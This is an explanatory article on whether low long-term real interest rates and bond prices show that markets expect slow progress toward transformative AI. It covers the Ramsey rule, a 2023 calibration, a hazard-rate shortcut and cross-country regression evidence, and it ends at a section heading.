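# Long-duration bonds and real interest rates as bets on slow AI progress

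## Long bonds, real yields and what it means to bet on the pace of AI

Long-duration bonds are loans, mostly to governments, that take decades to pay back, and their prices drop sharply when interest rates rise. In January 2023, three researchers, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that investors would have little reason to save if they thought AI would soon make everyone enormously richer or kill everyone. Long-term interest rates would then be much higher than they were. On this reasoning, anyone who owns long bonds is betting, knowingly or not, that AI will progress slowly, and anyone who bets against the bonds is betting on fast progress.

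### Why long bonds fall furthest

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower pays a fixed amount of yearly interest, called the coupon, and returns the original sum when the bond matures on a set date. The yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond until it matures.

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a guide from the US securities regulator, gives an example. An investor pays $1,000 for a ten-year Treasury bond with a 3% coupon, which pays $30 a year. A year later, new bonds pay 4%. Nobody will give $1,000 for $30 a year when the same money buys $40 a year elsewhere, so the investor who wants to sell has to accept about $925. At that price, the remaining nine years of payments yield the buyer 4%. If rates had fallen to 2% instead, the bond would have sold for $1,082.

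A longer bond loses more value. The owner of the ten-year bond misses out on $10 a year for nine years, but the owner of a 30-year bond with the same coupon misses out on it for 29. The $1,000 at the end is also much further away, so a higher rate reduces its present value much more. The same arithmetic gives a price after the rise of about $829 for the 30-year bond, compared with about $990 for a two-year bond.

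Investors measure this sensitivity by duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. *Brush Up on Bonds*, from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, gives the example of a bond with a duration of 10, which loses about 10% of its price. Duration rises with maturity and falls with the size of the coupon, because a bigger coupon returns more of the money early. The rule becomes less accurate as yield changes get larger. The 30-year bond above has a duration of about 19, but a one-point rise in its yield lowers its price by 17%.

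An owner who doesn't sell still receives every promised dollar, but earns 3% while new buyers earn 4%. The owner therefore still takes the loss, as lower income spread over the years.

### Nominal and real yields

An ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so its yield is nominal. If that yield is 5% and prices rise by 3% a year, the owner's purchasing power grows by about 2% a year. That 2% is the real yield, or real interest rate. It is the rate that matters for the AI argument because the argument concerns how much people will consume later in return for consuming less now. Nobody buying an ordinary bond knows what inflation will be over the next 30 years, so its real yield is partly a guess.

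Inflation-linked bonds remove most of the guesswork about real yields, because their yields are already adjusted for inflation. The American ones, called TIPS, have terms of 5, 10 and 30 years, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* page. Their principal, the sum on which the Treasury pays interest, rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index. If consumer prices rise by 10%, a $1,000 TIPS with a 2% rate has a principal of $1,100 and pays $22 a year, which buys about as much as the original $20 did. The ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% in early December 2026, according to Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*.

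TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real interest rates because TIPS are harder to trade quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, so buyers want some extra yield. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2010), in *Tips from TIPS*, found evidence that this liquidity premium has been fairly large. The premium also distorts the gap between nominal and TIPS yields, which traders use to forecast inflation.

Someone who bets against ordinary Treasury bonds because of AI is also betting on inflation, and could be right about AI but lose money on inflation. Betting against TIPS comes closer to isolating the real rate.

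### What counts as transformative AI

The argument is about "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and grantmaker, defined informally in 2016 as AI that changes the course of human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition is too vague for economic modelling, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, split it into two cases. They distinguish aligned AI, whose goals match human values and which raises world economic growth above 30% a year, from unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.

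The 30% figure, about ten times today's growth rate, comes from Tom Davidson's earlier work on "explosive growth". An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in a little over 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three and is almost 14 times its original size after a decade. Chow and his co-authors treat the number as a rough approximation. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set no growth threshold. They count any AI as transformative if it has a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether through consumption or through the risk of extinction.

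A world is fast if transformative AI arrives before the bond matures, and slow otherwise, so the same world can be fast for one bond and slow for another. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, the world is fast for a 30-year bond bought in 2026 and slow for a ten-year bond bought the same day.

"Slow" also covers a wide range of outcomes. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a conversation recorded in March 2026, Halperin said it was quite plausible that AI would bring something like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, with a surge in growth and AI companies making a lot of money, but nothing close to 30% growth. He would find even 5% growth in the American economy astounding, and he doubted that anyone could detect a change of that size from interest rates. All of these outcomes count as slow by this definition, so a person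 can expect AI to reshape whole professions and still be betting on slow AI.

### From AI to bond prices

The argument has three steps, and the first is about saving. The real interest rate balances what some people want to save against what others want to borrow. Someone who expects to be many times richer in ten years has little reason to save now, when money is comparatively scarce, and may prefer to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save either. If enough people with money come to expect either outcome, they save less, and borrowers have to offer a higher real rate to attract savings. Economists express this in a formula called the Ramsey rule, in which the real rate rises with expected growth and with the risk of death.

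Interest rates are useful mainly because both outcomes push them in the same direction. The share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret, even though they seem a more natural measure. Extinction would make the shares worthless. Explosive growth would bring larger profits, but also higher interest rates, which reduce what future profits are worth today. Chow and colleagues point out that the effect of higher rates can outweigh that of larger profits, so even good news about aligned AI might lower share prices.

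The second step is the bond arithmetic described above. When real yields rise, bonds lose value, and the longest bonds lose the most. AI doesn't have to arrive for this to happen, because prices move when investors change their expectations, which could be years before the economy looks any different.

The third step turns this into a bet. An investor who is long a bond owns it and gains when its price rises. An investor who is short gains when the price falls, typically by borrowing the bond, selling it and buying it back later for less. In the SEC's example, a short seller who sold at $1,000 and bought back at $925 would make $75, minus the coupons owed to the bond's lender and the cost of borrowing it. So if investors come to expect transformative AI, holders of long-duration bonds lose and short sellers gain.

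Bond prices follow from yields by arithmetic, but the claim that AI progress raises yields rests on economic theory and is much less certain. Andrews and Farboodi describe several models in which good news about AI lowers yields instead. Even if the theory is right, AI is only one of many things that move bonds. The real yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose by about two percentage points during 2022. Chow and colleagues had an incentive to attribute that rise to AI, but they thought high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes.

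### Long timelines or mispriced markets

The argument first appeared as a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. The economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted it the same month in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). The original post was fairly informal. Its historical evidence consisted of scatter plots that the authors judged by eye, and they said more than once that it was a blog post, not a journal article.

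In November 2023 they followed it with an academic paper, marked as preliminary, that added statistical tests and inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. By January 2025, when Marginal Revolution published another post on the subject, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), the paper had its present title, "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates". Its authors have kept revising it, and economists now cite a June 2026 version as Chow et al. (2026).

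The original post's argument was forceful because real rates were so low. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4%, so buyers agreed to lose about 70% of their purchasing power over half a century. It is hard to see why anyone would do this if they expected either great wealth or extinction within that time.

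Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The first is that transformative AI will take a long time to arrive, or in the field's terms, that timelines are long. Financial markets pool the knowledge of many well-paid people, and under the efficient market hypothesis, an asset's price already reflects all public information about it. If so, low real rates are evidence that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, and people who expect it within ten should reconsider.

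The other explanation is that the market is wrong, in which case investors could make a lot of money by betting against it. The paper estimated how much. Privately held Treasury debt was worth about $17 trillion, with an average duration of about four years, so a rise of three percentage points in yields would cut its value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity would account for a little over half of that loss, so investors could still make about $1 trillion if only long-term yields rose. The paper suggested two ways for people who believe in short AI timelines to act on this. They could short long-term government debt, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had publicly said he was doing, or borrow while rates were low and spend the money at once, for instance on AI safety work.

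The authors leaned towards the first explanation, though they presented it as one model among several that a forecaster should use. Halperin had not changed his mind by March 2026. Real rates had risen a good deal by then, but he said in the Mercatus Center conversation that they were still far below what the expectations of people in San Francisco would imply.

A third possibility is that the theory linking AI to interest rates is wrong or incomplete. Any test of whether a market price is correct also tests the model used to determine the correct price. The post acknowledges this difficulty, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970 as the joint hypothesis problem. Someone who rejects the theory can believe in short timelines, efficient markets and low real rates all at once, and so has no reason to short bonds because of AI.

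For a charity that funds AI safety work, expected profit isn't all that matters, because a dollar may do much more good in some scenarios than in others. Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, introduced the term mission hedging for holding assets that pay most in scenarios where the funder's problem is worse, as when a climate charity owns shares in an oil company. Mission leveraging means holding assets that pay most in scenarios where the problem is milder or easier to solve. It is unrelated to financial leverage, which means investing with borrowed money.

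## Why expected transformative AI should raise real interest rates, and by how much

The Ramsey rule is r = ρ + γg, where r is the real rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. The rule comes from one person's choice between spending a dollar now and lending it out to spend the proceeds later.

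### A saver's choice

Suppose a saver is thinking of lending one more dollar for a year. The cost is whatever satisfaction that dollar would have bought today. The benefit is the satisfaction from 1 + r dollars next year, and it shrinks if the saver is impatient, might be dead by then, or expects to be richer, since an extra dollar means less to a rich person. If the benefit is bigger than the cost, the saver should lend the dollar, and then consider lending another. The process stops when moving a dollar in either direction brings no gain:

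u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × β × s × u′(C₁)

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and u′ is marginal utility, the satisfaction from the last dollar spent. The factor β, a little below one, reflects impatience, and s is the probability of surviving the year. Economists call this condition the Euler equation, and nearly every model of saving includes some version of it.

To get a formula for r, economists usually assume that marginal utility is proportional to C^(−γ), where the smoothing parameter γ determines how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. Someone who becomes ten times richer gets a tenth as much from another dollar if γ = 1, and a hundredth as much if γ = 2. If consumption grows at rate g, the Euler equation becomes 1 + r = (1 + g)^γ / (βs). For small rates this is very close to r = ρ + γg, where ρ covers both impatience and the risk of death.

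Chow and colleagues work through a simple case in their forum post, with γ = 1 and ρ = 1%. The real rate is 3% if people expect 2% growth, and 31% if they are certain of 30% growth. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the post's historical data.

A single saver takes the interest rate as given and adjusts their spending, but a whole economy has less room to adjust. If everyone expects to be 30% richer next year, the rate has to rise until people are content to wait to spend that extra wealth, which in this example requires a rate of 31%.

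In the academic version of their argument, Chow and colleagues assume for simplicity that consumption can't respond at all, so all the adjustment comes through the interest rate. In a real economy, spending would adjust too. People who expected great wealth would spend more today, firms would have less money to invest, and the return on capital would rise over several years. Interest rates would still rise, but more slowly and probably by less than the formula implies.

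The choice of γ also makes a big difference when growth is certain. Economists usually put it somewhere between 0.5 and 5, which gives a real rate of anything from 16% to 151% when growth is 30%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 1.5, close to the 1.7 implied by a large review of American estimates. (Readers who go back to the originals should know that the forum post writes σ for γ, while the paper uses σ for its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The two sets of formulas look contradictory but agree.)

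### The risk of death

The forum post gives an extreme example of how the risk of extinction raises real interest rates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that if it survives, everyone's income will be the same as now. At a real rate of zero, someone who borrows $10 expects to repay only $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. Everyone would want to borrow. People become indifferent only when the rate reaches 100%, so that they repay $20 if humanity survives, or $10 on average.

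A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point, and a 5% chance raises it by a little over five. The effect doesn't depend on γ. It also doesn't require people to be selfish, since extinction would also kill the children for whom many people save.

Unlike the risk of extinction, the risk of a disaster that people survive, such as a war or a depression, tends to lower interest rates. Survivors would be poorer and badly need their savings, so people who fear such a disaster save more.

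Only events before a bond matures affect its yield in this way. David Beckworth, who hosted the Mercatus Center conversation, asked Halperin whether the eventual heat death of the universe should make interest rates very high. Halperin said it would, but only for loans of unimaginably long maturity. The same logic applies to growth. The forum post argues that it does not matter whether AI takes off slowly or suddenly, as long as consumption becomes high before the bond matures.

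### Why poor states count for more

Uncertainty about growth lowers the real rate. Suppose a saver with γ = 1 has an equal chance of seeing consumption double or halve next year. On average, consumption rises by 25%. But an extra dollar is worth half as much as today if consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves, so its average value is 1.25 times its value today. The saver therefore wants to save despite expecting to be richer, and with ρ = 1% would accept a real rate of about −19%. If the 25% growth were certain, the same saver would want 26%.

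When growth follows a bell curve (strictly, when the logarithm of consumption growth does), the Ramsey rule gains one more term:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

Here g is average log growth and Var is its variance. In ordinary times the last term hardly matters. If growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points, the term lowers the interest rate by 0.02 points with γ = 1 and 0.08 with γ = 2.

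AI creates uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow for decades, which differs from uncertainty about whether next year will be good or bad. An error about the permanent growth rate compounds over the life of a long bond, whereas good and bad years partly cancel out. In their appendix, Andrews and Farboodi derive a version of the formula in which the deduction for uncertainty about the permanent growth rate grows in proportion to the horizon.

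Uncertainty about growth can keep long-term real rates far below what expected growth would suggest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth jumps to 30% tomorrow and stays there, and a 50% chance that it stays at 2%. Expected growth is 16%. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the one-year real rate is about 15%, roughly what the simple rule would suggest, but the 30-year rate is only 5.4%, compared with 3% if there were no chance of a boom. Thirty years of 30% growth would make the economy about 2,600 times larger, so an extra dollar then would be worth very little to the person receiving it. Almost all of a 30-year bond's value today therefore comes from the 50% chance that the boom never happens.

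So it is a mistake to put someone's average growth forecast into r = ρ + γg and object that long-term rates are far below the result. The forum post avoids this mistake by using the full Euler equation when it puts numbers on AI timelines.

### Firms' demand for capital

The Ramsey rule describes the people who supply savings, but AI also affects the firms that want to use them. If firms expect AI to make new factories or data centres more profitable, they want to build more of them and will pay more to borrow, which puts upward pressure on real rates. Andrews and Farboodi treat this effect of good news about future productivity as a standard result of investment theory.

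In the Mercatus Center conversation, Halperin presented the two channels as two levels of an economics course. In the first, savers alone determine the long-run interest rate. They will lend as much as anyone wants at ρ + γg but nothing at a lower rate, so firms' plans affect how much they invest but not the rate they pay. In the second, savers lend more only at a higher rate, so the demand for capital also affects the rate.

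Adding a separate premium for investment to the Ramsey rate would double-count some of the effect. When firms borrow to build, somebody has to consume less now in return for more later, which means faster consumption growth, and the Ramsey rule already includes that growth. Investment demand does change the timing, because firms can bid up interest rates years before their projects produce anything. They can do this without expecting 30% growth, so a rise in real rates caused by data-centre borrowing is weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI.

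That borrowing is already large. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought such borrowing was probably pushing up interest rates. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Barr (2026) cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years.

Officials are cautious about how much this has moved rates overall. In a February speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Lisa Cook said that strong AI investment might have raised the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps inflation stable when employment is as high as it can sustainably be. She added that the effect could reverse once the productivity gains arrive, or if a larger share of income goes to the well-off. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *How is AI influencing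 interest rates?* (2026), spending on data centres pushes rates higher, but weaker housing investment was offsetting this as of August.

The capital channel is also less dependable in theory than the saving channel. Andrews and Farboodi cite Raj Chetty's work on investments that firms can't undo. If good news about productivity also leaves firms unsure what to build, they may wait, and borrow less in the meantime. Expected extinction would reduce borrowing too, because a firm that expects everyone to be dead in ten years has no reason to borrow for a 30-year project. This fall in demand for capital would offset some of the upward pressure that lower saving puts on interest rates.

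### Borrowing limits, generations and attitudes to risk

The derivation so far has assumed one household that can borrow as much as it likes. Real people can't, and many economic models account for this. Chow and colleagues survey these models and conclude that expected growth and the risk of death raise real rates in most of them, though not always by the same amount.

Borrowing limits lower the interest rate because people who know that nobody will lend to them after a bad year save more as a precaution. In a benchmark model by the economist Iván Werning, where individual bad luck is unrelated to the state of the wider economy, this extra saving lowers the rate by the same amount at every level of growth, so one more point of growth still adds γ points to the rate. If personal risks rise and fall with the economy, the formula is more complicated, but higher future consumption still raises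 the rate, other things equal.

Models with overlapping generations replace the immortal household with people who work, retire and die. In a simple version with two-period lives and γ = 1, the real rate equals ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. One percentage point of extra growth again raises the rate by one percentage point.

Other models use recursive preferences, which separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, two attitudes that γ combines. A person can hate gambling and still be happy to live modestly now and lavishly later. In these models, dislike of uneven consumption determines how growth affects the interest rate, and the effect of extinction risk is unchanged.

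Transformative AI can't move interest rates in advance unless someone expects it, but that someone may not have to be a consumer. Chow and colleagues point to a model in which households are short-sighted but financial traders look ahead, and the traders' expectations are enough to move the rate.

Growth may not raise rates if new goods keep money valuable, if people care only about consuming more than their neighbours, or if incomplete markets leave the people who price bonds without a share of the gains. A later section covers these exceptions.

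The rule also applies much more to long-term rates than to short-term ones. When a central bank raises its policy rate, prices and wages take time to adjust, and economic activity slows, so high real rates often accompany low growth over a year or two. Over ten or 30 years, prices have time to adjust, and high expected growth is supposed to raise rates.

### The 2023 calibration

Chow and colleagues' forum post put dates and probabilities into the Euler equation to see what particular AI forecasts would imply. It took its timeline from Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast transformative AI by comparing trends in computing power with the computing power of the human brain. Her 2022 estimates, once smoothed, gave a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052.

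In the model, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until AI arrives. If AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is misaligned and humanity goes extinct. Otherwise, growth jumps to 30% a year and stays there. The 15% figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. The authors set γ to 1 and impatience to 1%.

With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real interest rate of 2.8% at every maturity. With the baseline timeline, it gives a 30-year rate of 5.9%. The actual 30-year rate was 1.6% at the time, so the model's rate was more than a point too high even without AI. Chow and colleagues regard this as a known weakness of such a simple model, which leaves out precautionary saving among other things, and ask readers to focus on the difference of about three points between the two cases. That is reasonable if whatever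 lowers actual rates would lower them equally in both cases. It might not, since the prospect of transformative AI could itself make people save more as a precaution.

The post also varied the assumptions one at a time. Changing the chance of misalignment had little effect. The 30-year rate was 5.8% if AI was certain to be aligned and 6.3% if it was certain to kill everyone.

Timelines mattered far more. The baseline implies about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Scaling that down to 20% reduced the added yield from three percentage points to 1.1, and scaling it down to 10% reduced it to half a point. A 50% chance of arrival by 2032, with the same yearly probability afterwards, added 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13.0.

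As a check, the paper adds a 20% chance that the economy permanently stagnates by 2053, which it describes as higher than realistic. This cuts the effect of the baseline timeline by a third, to 2.1 percentage points. Stagnation can have this much effect even when a boom is much more likely, because savers value an extra dollar much more in a stagnant economy than in a booming one.

### A shortcut: the added yield is close to the arrival hazard

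A shortcut explains nearly all of these results. It is the author's own and doesn't appear in the forum post, though it has a formal basis in Andrews and Farboodi's equations.

A buyer today should value a default-free bond that pays one dollar in 30 years almost entirely for the possibility that transformative AI has not arrived by then. If AI has killed everyone, the dollar is worthless, and if AI has made everyone extremely rich, an extra dollar adds little to the owner's well-being.

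If the yearly probability of AI's arrival, called the hazard h, is constant, the chance that AI hasn't arrived after T years is e^(−hT). If the bond would yield r₀ in a world without AI, its price in that world would be e^(−r₀T). Multiplying that price by the chance that AI hasn't arrived gives e^(−(r₀ + h)T), which is the price of a bond yielding r₀ + h.

The arithmetic is the same as for a company that might go bankrupt. If there is a 5% chance each year that the borrower disappears and pays nothing, lenders want about five percentage points of extra interest. The difference here is that the government pays in full, but the money is no longer useful.

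For a 50% chance of arrival within five years, the hazard is ln 2/5, or 13.9% a year. For 50% within ten years it is ln 2/10, or 6.9%. The forum post's model gave 13.0 and 6.5 points. When the hazard changes over time, the added yield is its average over the life of the bond. The same calculation, applied to the post's other timelines, gives these results:

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate in the model | Shortcut |
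|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 45% by 2043 (baseline) | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

The shortcut is slightly too high each time because aligned AI takes a few years to make people rich. With γ = 1, a dollar is worth 77 cents after one year of 30% growth and about seven cents after ten. Extinction reduces its value to zero at once, so the model's rate is a little higher when misalignment is certain. The shortcut needs no correction in that case. The baseline timeline leaves about a 36% chance of no AI within 30 years, which implies the 6.3% yield in the post.

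It also explains why γ matters much less here than it did when growth was certain. A higher γ makes the dollar lose its value faster, but after ten years of 30% growth the dollar is already close to worthless, at seven cents with γ = 1 and half a cent with γ = 2. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) gives the extreme version. When γ is 2 or more, utility has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed, so past a certain level of wealth, further dollars add almost no satisfaction.

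Andrews and Farboodi reach the same conclusion more formally, using the stochastic discount factor. This is the value today of one more unit of consumption in a given future state, and it determines the price of every asset. They let it be zero after extinction and also in a "post-scarcity" economy, where everyone can consume as much as they like. Under their assumptions, the two outcomes affect bond prices identically, and the yearly probability of reaching either one adds to the yield.

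The shortcut also shows that the forum post assumes the 13.9% hazard continues for 30 years, which leaves less than a 2% chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived by then. Many people who think AI has an even chance of arriving within five years would put that chance higher. Someone who gives it 50% within five years and 80% within 30 should expect the 30-year yield to be about 5.4 points higher, not 13. Someone who gives it 50% within five years but thinks it will otherwise take a very long time should expect only 2.3 points, since there is a 50% chance that AI doesn't arrive during the bond's life.

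So a 30-year yield can rule out the post's five-year scenario without ruling out a high chance of AI in the next five years. The post's claim that markets were "decisively rejecting" very short timelines was stronger than its 30-year figures alone could support, because those figures reflected expectations about both the next few years and the following 25.

### When the shortcut fails

The shortcut works only if a dollar loses nearly all its value after AI arrives, and several things could prevent that. The simplest is a smaller boom. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5%, a dollar would keep most of its value for years. With γ = 1, the real rate could rise by at most three percentage points, even if the boom were certain and started tomorrow.

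Even if aligned AI raised growth to 30%, real interest rates would rise by at most about 28 percentage points when γ = 1, the same amount as growth. Someone who was practically certain that aligned AI would arrive within months would have a hazard rate far above that, so the shortcut would give an absurdly high yield. The rise in rates from expected extinction has no such limit.

A two-year bond matures before aligned AI has had time to make anyone very rich, so its yield should rise by much less than the hazard. The risk of extinction, by contrast, affects short and long bonds alike. In principle, comparing short and long yields could help to distinguish expectations of wealth from fears of extinction, but central banks influence short-term rates so much that the difference would be hard to see in practice.

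Adding the hazard to an otherwise unchanged yield also assumes that the timing of AI is unrelated to economic growth before and after it arrives. Andrews and Farboodi make a similar assumption but admit that it is unlikely to hold exactly, since more capable AI would probably both raise growth and bring the final transformation closer.

The argument fails most seriously when the people buying bonds end up poorer. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, uses an Euler equation with three possible outcomes for the coming year: no singularity, a singularity that humanity survives, and extinction. In the second outcome, the value of a dollar to a household depends on its own consumption, not the economy's. A worker who lost a job to AI and owned no shares would place a high value on each dollar a bond paid.

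When this equation is applied to a bond, the effect of AI on the yield can easily change sign. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a singularity in the coming year, and a 15% chance that a singularity would end in extinction. With γ = 1, AI raises the one-year yield only if the surviving household's consumption is more than 85% of what it would have been without the singularity. If consumption halves and γ is 2, a dollar becomes four times as valuable to the survivors. That outweighs the possibility of extinction, and the yield falls by about 2.4 points instead of rising by one.

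## Evidence that real rates follow expected growth and the risk of death

Economists have tested many times whether real rates rise with expected growth, but they disagree. Nobody has found a good way to test whether rates rise with the risk of extinction, so the evidence comes from how people save when their own lives are in danger.

### Measuring the real rate

For most of history governments issued only nominal bonds, so researchers have to estimate what inflation the buyers expected, usually with a statistical model that projects recent inflation forward. In September 2023, for instance, American inflation was 3.7% and falling fast. Chow and colleagues point out that a simple model would have forecast 3.7% for the coming year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The resulting real rate would have been one percentage point too low.

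Default risk causes a similar problem, because lenders charge more to a government that might not pay. Paul Schmelzing's estimates from historical archives show real rates jumping during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders feared default. The economist Tyler Cowen's "Third Law" is that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow, Halperin and Mazlish quoted it in their forum post and attributed the problem mostly to bad measurement.

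Their 2023 paper measures real rates in two ways. The first uses inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. These need no inflation forecast but have a short history, with British data starting in 1985 and American data in 1999. The second subtracts ten-year inflation forecasts from ten-year nominal yields. The survey firm Consensus Economics collected these forecasts from professional forecasters in 89 countries, and the same surveys provide forecasts of growth in GDP and consumption.

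Besides the liquidity premium, inflation-linked yields include a term premium, the extra yield investors want for the risk of holding a long bond. Chow and colleagues think both premiums are small or stable enough to ignore over long horizons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, are more worried because the premiums change over time. They use four statistical models to estimate the real rate without its term premium.

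Chow and colleagues adjust for default using the price of credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against a government failing to pay. They assume that bondholders would recover 60% of their money, calculate the yearly probability of default and subtract it from the yield. This deduction looks too large. If the insurance costs 1% a year and a default would cost lenders 40% of their money, the implied probability of default is about 2.5% a year, but lenders' expected loss is only 1%. Emerging economies often have both high default risk and high expected growth, so subtracting too much would make real rates in those economies look too low and hide some of the link with growth. When Chow and colleagues subtracted only the insurance price, the results were still significant and in the same direction.

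### The cross-country regressions

The paper then estimates how much higher the ten-year real rate is when forecasters expect faster growth over the same ten years. A coefficient of 0.6 means that the real rate is 0.6 percentage points higher when expected growth is one percentage point higher. R² is the share of the variation in real rates that expected growth accounts for. Each cell below gives the coefficient, R² and the number of observations.

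| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Nominal yields minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60; 0.21; 418 | 0.65; 0.27; 396 | 0.19; 0.01; 2,036 | 0.19; 0.01; 1,704 |
| Change between surveys | 0.99; 0.06; 389 | 0.50; 0.02; 370 | 0.42; 0.01; 1,945 | 0.23; 0.01; 1,636 |
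| Two-year change | 0.41; 0.03; 293 | 0.44; 0.05; 284 | 0.33; 0.01; 1,546 | 0.28; 0.02; 1,326 |
| Five-year change | 0.40; 0.03; 183 | 0.63; 0.10; 183 | 0.89; 0.04; 1,009 | 0.82; 0.08; 890 |

All 16 coefficients are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. The authors trust the changes more than the levels, because comparing two dates removes any constant error in a country's measured real rate. The 12 coefficients for changes average 0.53. In the simple Ramsey rule this number would be γ, the smoothing parameter, so the estimate is about half the value of 1 they used in their calibration.

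The observations are not fully independent, because ten-year forecasts change slowly and a global recession affects most of the countries at once. The main results also exclude every case in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or the real rate by more than three, because the measures are noisy in turbulent times. With these cases included, the coefficients keep their signs and most remain significant. But the main results still omit sudden, large revisions to growth forecasts, which are the kind of event that matters most for AI.

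### What a low R² means for reading bond yields

The coefficients support the theory, but the low R² values make it hard to infer investors' views about AI from bond yields. Among the comparisons of changes, the highest R² is 0.10, for five-year changes in consumption forecasts and linked-bond yields. There, when expected growth rose by an extra percentage point, real rates rose by an extra 0.63 points. The slope for predicting expected growth from real rates is R² divided by that coefficient, or about 0.16. So when real rates rose by an extra two points, expected growth was typically only about 0.3 points higher, and the rest of the rise in rates had other causes.

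Christensen and Rudebusch show how hard these causes can be to identify. Many estimates of the neutral real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch, who call the rise a puzzle, added up the movements in four such estimates during the days around news about government deficits, AI and monetary policy. Deficit news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news about AI and monetary policy accounted for none of it.

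Chow and colleagues accept that much besides growth moves real rates, but argue that an effect as large as that of transformative AI would outweigh everything else. This is reasonable for someone who is nearly certain that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, since that belief raises yields by ten percentage points or more in the forum post's model. The argument is weaker for someone with moderate beliefs, because a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds about one point, and the 30-year real rate rose by twice that in 2022 for reasons that probably had little to do with AI.

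Halperin has used the argument cautiously. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, from September 2025, he said he doubted the predictive power of models linking the economy to financial markets, so he looked only for giant changes in interest rates. In the Justified Posteriors podcast *Basil Halperin*, the hosts pressed him to turn yields into probabilities of transformative AI. He declined, and called the argument a "sanity check" on the shortest timelines, but said he would be surprised and interested if real rates rose by another percentage point. The ten-year real rate was then about 1.8%. By early December 2026 it had reached 2.95%, a rise of the size he mentioned, but these regressions can't show how much of it is due to AI.

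### Whether growth causes the higher rates

A correlation between growth forecasts and real rates doesn't show that one causes the other. Forecasters may take bond yields into account. An ageing population can also lower both growth and interest rates, because the workforce shrinks while people save for longer retirements.

Chow and colleagues planned to deal with this by using patents. The announcement of a valuable new patent should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, so if real rates then rise, growth expectations are the likely cause. The introduction to the November 2023 paper describes this test as part of the evidence, but the section for its results contains only the words "In progress".

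It is unclear whether they ever finished the patent test. The abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in the blog post *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), still says that higher growth expectations "cause" higher long-term rates, but it mentions only cross-country data. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version shows that real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth. "Cause" is too strong a word unless the patent test has worked.

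The evidence on actual growth is weaker still. The paper plots real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against each country's growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, and higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But a new ten-year period starts every year, so the periods overlap almost completely, and the four countries together provide only about a dozen separate decades. Real rates and growth also both fell over much of this time, which would make them look related even if they were not.

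The forum post has a much larger sample, with nominal yields and nominal growth for 39 rich countries since 1954. This sample adds little because both measures include inflation. A country with 10% inflation will usually have high nominal yields and high nominal growth even if real rates are unrelated to real growth. The post presents this as much weaker evidence.

### The studies that found little or no link

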